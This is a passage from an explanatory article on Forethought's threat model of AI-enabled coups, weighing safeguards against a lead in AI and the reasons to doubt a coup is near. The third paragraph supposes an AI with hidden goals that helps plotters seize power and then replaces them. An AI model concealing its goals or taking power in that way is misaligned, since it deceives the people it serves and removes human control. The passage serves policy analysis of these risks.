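Some of these safeguards conflict with efforts to get or keep a lead. A single national project might better protect model weights from Chinese spies, but it would also put fewer people in control of the most powerful AI. If the United States were two years ahead of China and developers didn't share access at home, those people could also have AI two years ahead of anything Congress and the courts could use. The Pentagon's use of several suppliers would help, although it adopted that policy to keep its systems running rather than to prevent a coup.

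There are good reasons to doubt that such a coup is close. The scenarios require AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and hacking, and some also require robots that can replace soldiers. In late 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. If several companies had similarly good models, people outside a plot could use them to discover or resist it. Forethought thinks the danger is much greater if one project pulls far ahead.

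The plotters would also have to trust their AI with weapons after removing the people who could restrain it. A system with hidden goals might help them take over and then replace them. This risk could deter a cautious plotter, though it should give everyone else little reassurance.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards before seizing power, but hopes they would still stop people who would seize it only if doing so were easy. Its less dramatic scenario, in which an elected leader gradually removes limits on his own power, needs the fewest new inventions. Even without armed robots, a government could use existing models to search for its opponents' minor legal violations and prosecute only those opponents.
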